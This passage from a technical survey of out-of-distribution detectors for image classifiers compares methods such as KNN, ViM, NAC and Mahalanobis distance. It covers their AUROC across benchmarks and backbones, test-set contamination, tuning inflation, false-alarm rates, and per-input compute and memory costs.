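The next table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on three larger benchmarks. NAC's near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 comes from a rerun by Canevaro and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues tested near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10. KNN's near-OOD figure on CIFAR-100 is calculated from Pasarkar and Dieng's six-set average.

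| Detector | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 80.91 / 79.77 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| MDS | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| RMDS | 80.15 / 82.92 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| ViM | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| KNN | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
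| NAC | 75.94 / 86.98 | – | – / 95.29 |

On CIFAR-100, NAC has by far the best far-OOD average, but its near-OOD result is more than 4 points below MSP's. Its far-OOD results also vary by dataset. It beats KNN by 10.79 points on handwritten digits, 8.25 on house numbers and 5.66 on textures. On the scenes in Places365, however, NAC scores 73.05%, below KNN (79.43%), MSP (79.22%) and RMDS, which is the best of the seven at 83.40%.

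NAC still has the highest simple average of these detectors over all six CIFAR-100 test sets, at about 83.3%. But four of the six sets are far-OOD, and three of those contain digits or textures, so someone who expects unfamiliar objects or scenes would have reason to prefer RMDS or KNN.

NAC may do poorly on both objects and scenes because it relies on earlier layers in this network, and both kinds of image resemble CIFAR-100's photographs in low-level appearance. The layer experiment confirms that NAC relies on those layers, but it gives only averages, so it doesn't test the rest of the explanation.

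Liu and colleagues instead blame the CIFAR-100 network's low accuracy, but their ImageNet results count against this. The ImageNet ResNet-50 is slightly less accurate (76.18% against 77.25%), yet NAC reaches 94.57% on it using only the last block. The two accuracies are not strictly comparable because ImageNet has ten times as many classes, but low accuracy clearly doesn't prevent NAC from working.

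On ImageNet's full-spectrum test, which counts altered images of known classes as ID, NAC's near-OOD AUROC was 59.48%. Zhang and colleagues report 60.79% for MSP in the same setting with a ResNet-50. NAC's near-OOD lead on CIFAR-10 therefore does not appear to carry over to either larger dataset. On far-OOD images, however, NAC's 87.48% is well above MSP's 72.32%.

### KNN and ViM fall below softmax confidence on ImageNet

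On ImageNet's near-OOD images, KNN reaches 71.10% and ViM 72.08%, both below MSP's 76.02%. On far-OOD images, both outscore MSP, KNN by about 5 points and ViM by about 7.

Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the low scores of KNN and ViM. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) reran the detectors on the same ResNet-50 and used the test images to choose the number of neighbours for KNN and the subspace dimension for ViM. Even with this unfair advantage, KNN reached only 71.48% on near-OOD images and ViM 72.07%.

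For ViM, the residual is responsible, since it costs almost 4 points compared with energy alone.

KNN's result is harder to explain. Its near-OOD margin over MSP falls steadily as the number of classes rises:

| Benchmark | Known classes | KNN minus MSP, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | +2.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.09 |
| ImageNet-200 | 200 | −1.77 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | −4.92 |

A plausible reason is that with more classes, the training images fill the feature space more densely, so an unfamiliar object is more likely to land near some of them. It may also land between several similar classes, where KNN finds close neighbours but the classifier splits its softmax probability among those classes. The four benchmarks also differ in their images, test sets and networks, so the trend is only suggestive. A cleaner test would train one architecture on increasingly large subsets of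 ImageNet and keep the OOD images fixed.

KNN discards feature length, which may also contribute to the near-OOD deficit. Liu and Qin improved KNN's results on this network by adding a length term, but they averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD sets, so it is unclear how much of the near-OOD deficit the term would remove.

ASH scored highest on ImageNet in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. It removes the smaller activations in a late layer and rescales the rest before computing the energy score. On the ResNet-50, it reached 78.17% near-OOD and 95.74% far-OOD, the latter slightly above NAC's result. On CIFAR-10, it reached only 75.27% near-OOD and 78.49% far-OOD, far below MSP on both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no detector is best on every benchmark.

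### A different backbone can reverse the order

Liu and colleagues give ImageNet far-OOD results for two networks, a ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. Both were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Averaged over iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures, the AUROC percentages are:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.23 | 86.04 |
| Energy | 89.47 | 78.98 |
| MDS | 74.25 | 92.60 |
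| RMDS | 86.38 | 92.60 |
| ViM | 92.68 | 92.84 |
| KNN | 90.18 | 90.81 |
| ASH | 95.74 | 51.55 |
| NAC | 95.29 | 93.16 |

ASH falls from first place to little better than chance, while plain Mahalanobis distance rises from last place to within 0.6 points of the lead. KNN and ViM change by less than a point. NAC is the only detector here in the top two on both networks, but it leads ViM by only 0.32 points on the transformer, and that lead comes entirely from Textures. ViM and both Mahalanobis detectors score higher than NAC on the other two test sets.

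Zhang and colleagues suspect that many post-hoc detectors work poorly with transformers because they were designed for convolutional networks. One such detector, ASH, rescales ResNet features, which are never negative because they are outputs of ReLU units. A transformer's features can be negative, so a rule based on activation size could behave quite differently, though nobody has yet tested this for ASH. The evidence is better for Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein showed works best where feature lengths vary little and classes have similar variances, as in some vision transformers.

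Even two networks with the same architecture can give very different results. On iNaturalist, the energy score has an AUROC of 79.30% with the ViT-B/16 that Liu and colleagues used and 98.66% with the one Rakotoarivony used. MSP rises less, from 88.19% to 96.13%, so energy is worse than MSP on the first network and better on the second. Rakotoarivony's result for ViM, 99.41%, is identical to the figure in the original ViM paper, which suggests that both used the same network, first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. If so, pre-training is the most obvious difference between the two ViT-B/16 networks.

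Smaller changes in training also affect detectors' scores. For Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet networks, training with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup, which adds blends of different images, raised MSP's from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%.

NAC's performance varied less in a similar test. Liu and colleagues applied it to three ImageNet networks trained with methods designed for OOD detection. Its far-OOD AUROC ranged from 93.28% to 94.61%, at least 3 points higher than the AUROC of the detection scores intended for those networks. All three results were below the 95.29% NAC reached with ordinary training.

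### Averages over 17 networks

Lee and Kang reduce the influence of any one backbone by averaging over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. They ran every detector themselves, but did not include NAC. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC:

| Detector | ImageNet, 11 networks | CIFAR-100, 6 architectures |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.17 / 85.24 | 78.06 / 74.95 |
| Energy | 71.75 / 78.52 | 78.53 / 76.98 |
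| KNN | 76.05 / 89.66 | 78.00 / 80.05 |
| ViM | 76.86 / 91.20 | 75.35 / 81.27 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.93 / 92.28 | 75.38 / 81.23 |
| VarRatio | 81.98 / 93.82 | 76.54 / 82.84 |

KNN and ViM still score below MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD images, but only by 1.12 and 0.31 points, so their much larger deficits on the ResNet-50 are partly specific to that network. The averages for KNN and ViM are slightly inflated because Lee and Kang again chose the detectors' settings on the test images, separately for each network.

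On CIFAR-100, KNN and ViM score almost the same overall, at 79.37% and 79.30%. ViM scores higher on far-OOD images here, whereas KNN scored 0.70 points higher on them with OpenOOD's ResNet-18. The choice of architectures may explain the reversal, but Lee and Kang also trained for longer and prepared some of the test images differently.

The best overall average on both benchmarks belongs to VarRatio, which Lee and Kang designed as a reference score with no settings to tune. It normalises the features and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ to each class, as Mahalanobis++ does. It then compares the smallest distance with the variance of all the distances:

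$$S_{\mathrm{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

A higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. Suppose two images are both at a distance of 10 from their nearest class, so Mahalanobis++ gives them the same score. The first is at a distance of 40 from each of two other classes, and the second is at 16 from each. The variances of these distances are 200 and 8, which gives scores of −3.0 and 0.2. The second image looks more likely to be OOD because it isn't much closer to one class than to the others.

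VarRatio improved on Mahalanobis++ for all 11 ImageNet networks. The gain was 9.44 points on MobileNetV3-Large, a small network for mobile devices, but only 0.05 on ConvNeXtV2-B. Although VarRatio had the best average, MSP and energy did better on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images.

Energy's AUROC varies the most of the detectors in the table, from 52.5% to 90.4% depending on the ImageNet network. A developer who can't test a detector on the intended network may care more about its worst result than its average.

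### Different test sets change the scores too

ViM's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 81.70% in OpenOOD and 90.95% in Rakotoarivony's comparison. The second figure is for a DenseNet and six test sets: SVHN, Textures, Places365, iSUN, and cropped and resized versions of LSUN. OpenOOD uses the first three but leaves out resized LSUN because of its artefacts.

MSP's AUROC was slightly lower in the second test, at 75.62% compared with 77.76%, and ViM's lead over it grew from about 4 points to 15. On CIFAR-10, ASH's position relative to MSP changed even more, from 12 points behind in OpenOOD to nearly 3 points ahead in Rakotoarivony's comparison, at 94.93% against 92.17%.

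Both the network and most of the test sets changed, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered more. Running both networks on the three shared datasets would separate the two effects. Until then, ViM's 90.95% is comparable only with other results from the same experiment.

Rakotoarivony responds to such reversals with MME, a score that combines ViM, the distance to the nearest class mean, and an energy score computed from rescaled features. MME also rates an image as more likely to be in-distribution when the nearest class mean and the largest logit indicate the same class. With the BiT network, the two agreed on 74% of ImageNet images but on only 32% to 52% of the images in each OOD set.

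MME had the highest average AUROC in all four of Rakotoarivony's main comparisons. Its lead over the next-best detector ranged from 0.12 points on a ViT to 1.53 points on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. The paper's mathematical argument adds little support, because it shows only that multiplying scores together can increase the difference between the average ID and OOD scores. Multiplying a score by 10 also increases that difference, without changing the AUROC.

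### CLIP, DINOv2 and other large pre-trained backbones

Foundation models are networks pre-trained on very large datasets for use in many tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them, CLIP and DINOv2, on ImageNet and compared them with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. All three used a ViT-Base backbone. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and can classify an image by comparing it with written class names. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, so the team added a published linear layer, already trained on its frozen features, to predict the ImageNet classes.

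DINOv2 gave better OOD detection than the ordinary classifier in every near-OOD and far-OOD comparison. It also classified ID images more accurately. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

These tests used only MSP and the largest logit as detection scores, because most other detectors don't work with CLIP's way of classifying. The results show that a better backbone can improve even a very simple detector, but they don't rank KNN, ViM and NAC. The larger training collections may have included objects from the OOD test classes, which could make those objects easier to tell apart from ImageNet's classes.

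ViM is usually weak on near-OOD images, but Rozumnyi and colleagues' results with EVA02-L, another large pre-trained transformer, suggest that a strong backbone can overcome this weakness.

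## What a high AUROC does and does not show

There are several reasons to doubt the AUROC figures for KNN, ViM and NAC. Some OOD test images show classes the network knows, and researchers tune detectors on OOD images. A detector may also separate images by the dataset they come from rather than by whether their subject is new. Li and colleagues argue that scores of this kind address the wrong question. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms to expect when OOD inputs are rare.

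### Test images that show known classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues audited the OOD test sets for ImageNet and found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the images they checked from Places, 57.0% of those from Species and 41.6% of those from SSB-hard. OpenImage-O and iNaturalist had relatively few such images. Some of the categories themselves overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and hay in ImageNet. Other images happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as an aeroplane in a picture of the sky.

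These errors can penalise the better model. One test image shows a flying fox (a large bat) with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the test counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly rejected.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated images from their samples and retested a vision transformer. On Species, the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had made both detectors look worse than they were and made the difference between them look smaller.

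NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a replacement for the older test sets, has 64 classes and excludes ambiguous images. For a ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, ViM was the best detector on the older sets. On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance was best, accepting an average of 27.5% of OOD images as in-distribution. Relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth to second with 31.2%, and ViM accepted 32.6%. Cleaner labels may not be the only reason for the new ranking, because NINCO also contains different subjects from the older sets.

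KNN's weakness on near-OOD ImageNet images isn't explained by contamination, because it also appears on NINCO, which was screened to exclude ImageNet classes. With a ResNet-50, KNN's AUROC on NINCO was 76.3%, compared with 81.5% for MSP and 81.3% for ViM.

SSB-hard is a bigger problem because it makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet. A detector that ranked every truly OOD image below every ID image, but scored the contaminated images like ID images, would have an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard. It would rank the ID image higher in every comparison with the 58.4% of images that are truly OOD, but in only half of the comparisons with the other 41.6%.

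ViM's 92.7% on SSB-hard with EVA02-L is well above that. If Rozumnyi and colleagues used the original images, ViM must have ranked the contaminated images as less familiar than ID images in at least 82% of comparisons. A likely reason is that EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes. It could therefore have learned distinctions finer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as the one between a rainbow lorikeet and lorikeets in general. By the audit's definition, part of ViM's AUROC comes from rejecting images that it should accept.

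The audit covered only ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD removes known overlaps from Tiny ImageNet and Places365. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) looked for a different error, in which researchers label a class as OOD but leave its images in the detector's training data. On a set of scanned documents, this error gave one detector an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. After Balachandran removed the class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

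The warning sign for this error is a class that a linear classifier can separate almost perfectly if given the OOD labels, but on which no ordinary detector reaches an AUROC of 65%. In a controlled test on CIFAR networks, this sign appeared in 18 of 20 deliberately contaminated settings and in one of 32 clean ones. Balachandran then checked 24 standard benchmark pairs and found the sign in only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard for detectors even without contamination.

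### Tuning on OOD images

OpenOOD tunes CIFAR-10 detectors on Tiny ImageNet images. Zhang and colleagues excluded the test classes from these images, so a detector can't benefit from having been tuned on a test class. But the images come from the same source as a near-OOD test set and were shrunk in the same way, so settings that respond to those shared traits could do well on both the tuning and the test images.

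NAC could gain the most from tuning on Tiny ImageNet, because it has 12 settings for four layers, while KNN has only $k$ and MSP has none. NAC leads KNN by 0.42 points on Tiny ImageNet and by 0.05 on CIFAR-100. We would expect this pattern if the tuning helped, but both differences are too small to support a conclusion. If NAC's lead on Tiny ImageNet were also 0.05 points, its near-OOD lead would fall from 0.24 points to 0.05.

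The shared source can't easily explain NAC's larger leads on house numbers and textures, because those images look little like Tiny ImageNet photographs. NAC may still benefit from being tuned on real OOD images of any kind. Liu and colleagues found that its AUROC is very sensitive to the steepness setting, so a developer without suitable tuning images could get much worse results than the published ones.

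A detector tuned on synthetic noise instead of real OOD images can do about as well as NAC. The Vendi Novelty Score, which Pasarkar and Dieng tuned this way, came close to NAC's average on CIFAR-10. NAC itself might still score lower if it were tuned on noise. Noise differs from photographs mainly in low-level appearance, so tuning on it might favour NAC's early layers too much. Retuning NAC on noise and repeating the benchmark would show whether its score drops.

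Another substitute is to retrain the classifier with some of its own classes left out and use those classes as OOD examples. Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100 to choose the single constant in a Mahalanobis-type score. The tuned score did worse than VarRatio, their score with no settings, and the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on which classes they left out.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the new class

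Lee and Kang also measured how much of the benefit from fitting a detector on OOD images carries over to a new OOD dataset. Under the usual protocol, they fitted a score on one half of each OOD dataset, such as Textures, and tested it on the other half. Under the hold-out protocol, they fitted the score only on the other OOD datasets and tested it on the same half as before. They call the difference between the two AUROCs the inflation.

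They repeated this with scores of increasing flexibility. The simplest had one adjustable constant, and others combined 13 summary measures, such as the distance to the nearest class and the gap between the two largest logits. The most flexible could weight every number in the feature vector. The table gives AUROC percentages under the usual and hold-out protocols, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures:

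| What Lee and Kang fitted on OOD images | ImageNet, usual / hold-out | CIFAR-100, usual / hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 / 89.13 | 80.84 / 80.84 |
| One constant, chosen on the tested dataset | 89.91 / 89.39 | 82.28 / 80.75 |
| 13 measures, linear combination | 92.09 / 90.15 | 85.23 / 80.42 |
| 13 measures, neural network | 93.37 / 89.84 | 87.62 / 79.77 |
| Whole feature vector, linear combination | 98.91 / 91.65 | 94.51 / 74.70 |

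On CIFAR-100, fitting the whole feature vector seems to raise VarRatio's AUROC by almost 14 points, but on an unseen OOD dataset it lowers the AUROC by 6 points. The error rates differ even more. On ImageNet, the same kind of fit accepted 4.98% of OOD images under the usual protocol and 35.32% under the hold-out protocol.

Ordinary overfitting does not explain the inflation, because the usual protocol already tests on new images. Enlarging the neural network from 13 to about 540,000 fitted values raised the inflation by only 1.61 points. The inflation depended more on whether the score could reflect which known class an image resembled.

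To show this, Lee and Kang fitted a linear combination of the distances from an image to every class. In one version, each class's distance had a fixed place in the list, so the fit could learn that images from a particular OOD dataset tend to lie near a class such as "spider web". In the other version, they sorted the distances by size, which hid which class each distance belonged to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.33 points with the fixed order and 3.11 points with the sorted order. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83 points, respectively.

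For linear scores, they derived a formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average ID feature to the average feature of OOD dataset $t$, measured relative to the usual spread of the features. Let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. The loss of separation on moving to the hold-out protocol is

$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

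Suppose an OOD dataset is displaced from the ID data by 3 units, in a direction 60 degrees from that of the other OOD datasets. A score fitted on that dataset separates it from ID data by the full 3 units, which for Gaussian scores gives an AUROC of 98.3%. A score fitted on the other datasets uses their direction, so it separates the dataset from ID data by only 1.5 units, which gives 85.6%. Over 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured inflation.

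KNN, ViM and NAC do not learn a direction from OOD images, so most of this inflation shouldn't affect them. Tuning them under OpenOOD is closer to choosing one constant on a designated validation dataset, which produced no measurable inflation on either benchmark. Lee and Kang's validation datasets were also among their test sets, however, which slightly weakens that result. NAC has more settings, but each applies to all the neurons in a layer, so they are hard to fit to one particular dataset. Severe inflation is therefore unlikely for NAC, although Lee and Kang did not test it.

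Even a detector that was never fitted on OOD images can respond to a dataset's general appearance. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) gives an extreme example from eight benchmarks in which all the training images come from one domain. A Mahalanobis detector built on a separate "teacher" network had an average FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other domains, but its FPR95 was 81.21% on new classes from the same domain, which share the training images' visual style.

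Rozumnyi and colleagues suspect that even NINCO gives detectors some help of this kind, because its images did not go through ImageNet's own collection process. They also tested detectors on 655 mislabelled images that did go through it. With EVA02-L, the best detector's FPR95 on these images was 3.8 times its value on NINCO, and every detector accepted at least 64.4% of them on all eight ImageNet classifiers tested. The shared source is one possible reason. Another is that people had already confused these images with a known class, and more than half show close relatives of the class on the original label.

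### Blurred and restyled images of known classes

OpenOOD's full-spectrum test checks whether a detector wrongly rejects images of known classes because they look unusual. Its in-distribution set includes corrupted and restyled images of known classes, as well as a newly collected version of ImageNet's validation set.

For most detectors, near-OOD AUROC was more than 10 points lower than on the standard test. With a ResNet-50, MSP lost about 15 points and KNN about 19, which left KNN close to chance. A high score on the standard test therefore doesn't show that a detector responds only to new classes. MOS, a training method that groups the classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Varied training images also helped. AugMix training raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, a detector that compares features with stored class patterns, from 61.21% to 69.66%.

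Zhang and colleagues argue that people would not call a blurry photo of a dog something new, and that rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to handle such images. But the ResNet-50 classified only 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, compared with 76.18% of the ordinary ones. Rejecting an image that the network would have misclassified is useful, even though the test counts the rejection as an error. Which score matters more, the full-spectrum or the standard one, depends on whether the system should reject only new classes or anything it is likely to get wrong.

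### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection. Distance-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and confidence-based detectors measure whether the classifier has low confidence in its label. Neither measures directly whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features the network uses to tell the two apart.

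A familiar image can have an uncertain label. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores separated these photographs from the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Distance-based detectors also lack a way to identify which features matter. Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to select the most useful principal components for Mahalanobis distance. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so the networks' features already contained much of the necessary information. But the best components for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and in practice there are no OOD images available for choosing them.

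A better model of the training data would not necessarily help. In one of their examples, ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring each point by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also penalises ID points far to the left. Scoring by a wrong density, centred far to the left, ranks points from left to right and gives 92.1%. The wrong density does better because its errors happen to match where the OOD data lie. Neither the true ID density nor KNN's density estimate contains that information.

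Li and colleagues also tried adding an "anything else" class. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did not recognise hamsters and mice as OOD, which are more like porcupines than cups.

The argument shows convincingly that a classifier's features are not guaranteed to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. How often they fail depends on what the network had to learn. In Li and colleagues' three-class example, Mahalanobis distance could barely separate dogs from the known classes. When the network is trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, KNN detects the unfamiliar objects of CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 89.73%. Li and colleagues recommend pre-training on many classes, although they found that it does not fully solve the problem.

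One of their examples of failure on OOD images is also weaker than it looks. Confidence-based scores did no better than chance on the "striped" category of Textures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that images in this category often show zebras. Zebras are an ImageNet class, so some of that confidence was justified.

Their argument is stronger for pairs of similar species. A ViT with Mahalanobis distance, the best combination in the NINCO tests, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images as in-distribution, often classifying them as sea lions. A ViT classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of the same images as fur seals. The difference is therefore visible in the photographs, but training a network to recognize sea lions does little to preserve that difference in its features.

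Balachandran describes the leaked-class error as complementary to Li and colleagues' critique, because removing the class corrects the error, while the limit Li and colleagues describe remains on clean data. The experiments on clean data support their critique. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without those labels matched it.

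### Rare OOD inputs and false alarms

AUROC does not change with the proportion of OOD inputs, but the usefulness of an alarm does. On CIFAR-10, KNN has a near-OOD FPR95 of 34.01%. By OpenOOD's definition, this is the share of ID inputs flagged at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. If a system receives 10,000 inputs and 100 of them are OOD, the expected result is:

| | OOD inputs | ID inputs | Total |
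|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 3,367 | 3,462 |
| Accepted | 5 | 6,533 | 6,538 |

When 1% of inputs are OOD, fewer than 3% of the detector's alarms are correct. If half the inputs were OOD, about 74% of its alarms would be correct at the same threshold, and its AUROC would still be 90.64%. With 1% OOD inputs, the detector would have to flag no more than 0.96% of ID inputs for at least half its alarms to be correct.

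Some of the false alarms may be useful because they flag images the classifier gets wrong. The CIFAR-10 network is 95.06% accurate, so it should misclassify about 490 of the 9,900 ID images. Even if KNN flagged all of those, nearly 2,900 false alarms would still be for correctly classified images.

An operator can choose a less sensitive threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs. This would limit the false alarms to 495, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs. In Sun and colleagues' test with a contrastively trained network, KNN accepted 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images as ID at that setting. At that rate, it would catch about 61 of the 100 OOD inputs, and about 11% of its alarms would be correct.

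Whether such a detector is worth using depends on what happens to the flagged inputs. If each alarm stops a machine, 3,367 false alarms are probably too many. If a person reviews the flagged images, they have about two thirds fewer to check than if they reviewed every image, and the share of OOD inputs is about 1 in 1,300 among the accepted images, compared with 1 in 100 among all images.

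## What each detector costs per input

Setting up a detector takes time, but only once, before the system goes into use. After that, the detector adds processing time for every image and takes up memory.

### Operations added to the forward pass

Counting multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) measures computing work independently of the hardware. The ResNet-18 backbone performs about 0.56 billion multiply-adds across its layers for one CIFAR-10 image, and the ResNet-50 backbone performs about 4.1 billion for one ImageNet image.

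Exact KNN compares the input with every stored feature. Because all the features have length 1, each comparison needs only a dot product, which takes one multiply-add per feature dimension. On CIFAR-10, the search therefore takes 50,000 × 512 = 25.6 million multiply-adds, about 5% as many as the network's forward pass. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images and 2,048 feature dimensions, so the search takes 2.6 billion, or 64% as many as the ResNet-50's forward pass.

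In the table below, $P$ is the number of feature dimensions, $C$ the number of classes and $n$ the number of stored features. The counts leave out small steps such as exponentials and sorting. MSP and energy consist almost entirely of such steps, so they aren't in the table.

| Detector | Multiply-adds | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | $P+C$ | 522 | 3,048 |
| NCI | $2P$ | 1,024 | 4,096 |
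| VNS, using $K$ classes | $(K+1)P$ | 1,024 | 0.21 million |
| RMDS | $(C-1)(P+C)$ | 4,698 | 3.0 million |
| NAC, layer4 only | $(C+1)P$ | 5,632 | 2.1 million |
| ViM | $P(P-D)$ | 0.13 million | 2.1 million |
| Mahalanobis, one whitening step | $P^2+CP$ | 0.27 million | 6.2 million |
| Mahalanobis, class by class | $CP^2$ | 2.6 million | 4.2 billion |
| KNN, full bank | $nP$ | 25.6 million | 2.6 billion |
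| NAC, all four blocks | backward pass to layer1 | 0.40 billion | 3.3 billion |
| Backbone alone | forward pass | 0.56 billion | 4.1 billion |

VNS uses $K = 1$ on CIFAR-10 and $K = 100$ on ImageNet, the largest values in its paper's automatic search for settings. ViM's principal subspace has $D = 1,000$ dimensions on ImageNet, as its paper recommends, and 256 on CIFAR-10, the middle of the recommended range.

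On ImageNet, ViM's main step projects a feature vector onto 1,048 residual directions, which takes 2,048 × 1,048 = 2.1 million multiply-adds. Wang and colleagues describe this overhead as comparable to the network's last linear layer, which takes 2.0 million. On CIFAR-10, the last layer has only ten outputs and takes 5,120 multiply-adds. ViM takes about 26 times as many, but that is still only 0.02% of the whole network's computation.

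A developer can reduce ViM's computation further when $D$ is small. By Pythagoras, the residual's squared length equals the squared length of the shifted feature minus the squared length of its projection onto the principal subspace. With $D = 10$, the projection takes only ten dot products, and the total falls to about 5,600 multiply-adds.

### Mahalanobis distance needs only one whitening step

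The Mahalanobis formula appears to need a separate multiplication by the matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ for every class. On ImageNet, that would take 4.2 billion multiply-adds, slightly more than running the ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues say the detector requires a lot of computation for this reason, and Pasarkar and Dieng describe the computation as proportional to $CP^2$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $P$ is the number of features.

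Because all classes share the same covariance, however, most of this work is unnecessary. Any invertible covariance matrix allows the factorisation $\Sigma^{-1} = A^\top A$, so

$$(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = \|Ah - A\mu_c\|^2$$

The detector can compute every $A\mu_c$ during setup. For a new input, it multiplies the feature by $A$ once, a step called whitening, and then measures the Euclidean distance to each of the $C$ whitened class means.

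In the earlier example with variances of 4 and 0.25, $A$ multiplies the first number by 1/2 and the second by 2. The features (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) become (1.5, 0) and (0, 3). Their squared distances from the class mean at the origin are 2.25 and 9, the same as before. On ImageNet, this method takes 6.2 million multiply-adds, nearly 700 times fewer than the class-by-class calculation.

Relative Mahalanobis distance can take even less compute. On CIFAR-10, it depends on only nine weighted sums of the features, so it takes about as much compute as the last linear layer. This saving requires custom code, because a direct implementation computes both distances in full and subtracts one from the other.

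### How far back NAC's gradient has to go

NAC's cost depends mostly on which blocks it uses. Only an average and the last linear layer separate layer4 from the logits, so no convolution stands in the way of the gradient. For neuron $n$, the gradient of NAC's KL divergence with respect to the penultimate feature is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial h_n} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} W_{nc}\,(p_c-u_c)$$

Each position in the neuron's feature map receives an equal share of this gradient. Averaging the product of output and gradient over the $s$ positions then gives $h_n/s$ times the sum above. A developer can therefore compute every layer4 state from the penultimate feature, the softmax probabilities and the weights, without automatic differentiation. On CIFAR-10, this takes 5,632 multiply-adds.

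To get the gradient at layer3, NAC has to backpropagate through all the convolutions of layer4. A convolution takes about as much work backward as forward, because each weight multiplies gradient values instead of activations. NAC doesn't need gradients for the weights, so its backward pass takes about half the work of one in training.

| Blocks NAC uses | CIFAR-10, share of forward pass | ImageNet, share of forward pass |
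|---|---|---|
| layer4 | under 0.01% | 0.05% |
| layer4 and layer3 | 24% | 20% |
| layer4 to layer2 | 48% | 56% |
| All four | 72% | 81% |

A backward pass also needs information that ordinary inference discards, such as which ReLU units were active. The system has to store this information for every image in a batch. Software that supports only forward passes can't run the multi-block version.

### Memory

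With 32 bits per number, the detectors need to store the following amounts of data:

| Stored data | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| NCI: training mean | 2 KB | 8 KB |
| fDBD: training mean and distances between weight vectors | 2 KB | 4 MB |
| VNS: one direction per class | 20 KB | 8 MB |
| NAC: histograms for four blocks | 0.8 MB | 2.7 MB |
| ViM: residual directions | 0.5 MB | 8.6 MB |
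| Mahalanobis: whitening matrix and class means | 1.1 MB | 25 MB |
| KNN: feature bank | 102 MB | 10.5 GB |
| Backbone's own weights | 45 MB | 102 MB |

KNN is the only detector here that takes up more memory than the backbone's weights. Its bank of ImageNet features is about 100 times the size of ResNet-50's weights, which is too large for many phones and embedded devices, even if they could search it quickly enough.

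*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), which uses detection scores to choose among altered versions of an image, stores KNN's features with 16 bits per number. This would halve the ImageNet bank to 5.2 GB. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports nearly 20 GiB for the same bank, which matches 64-bit storage.

### Setup time

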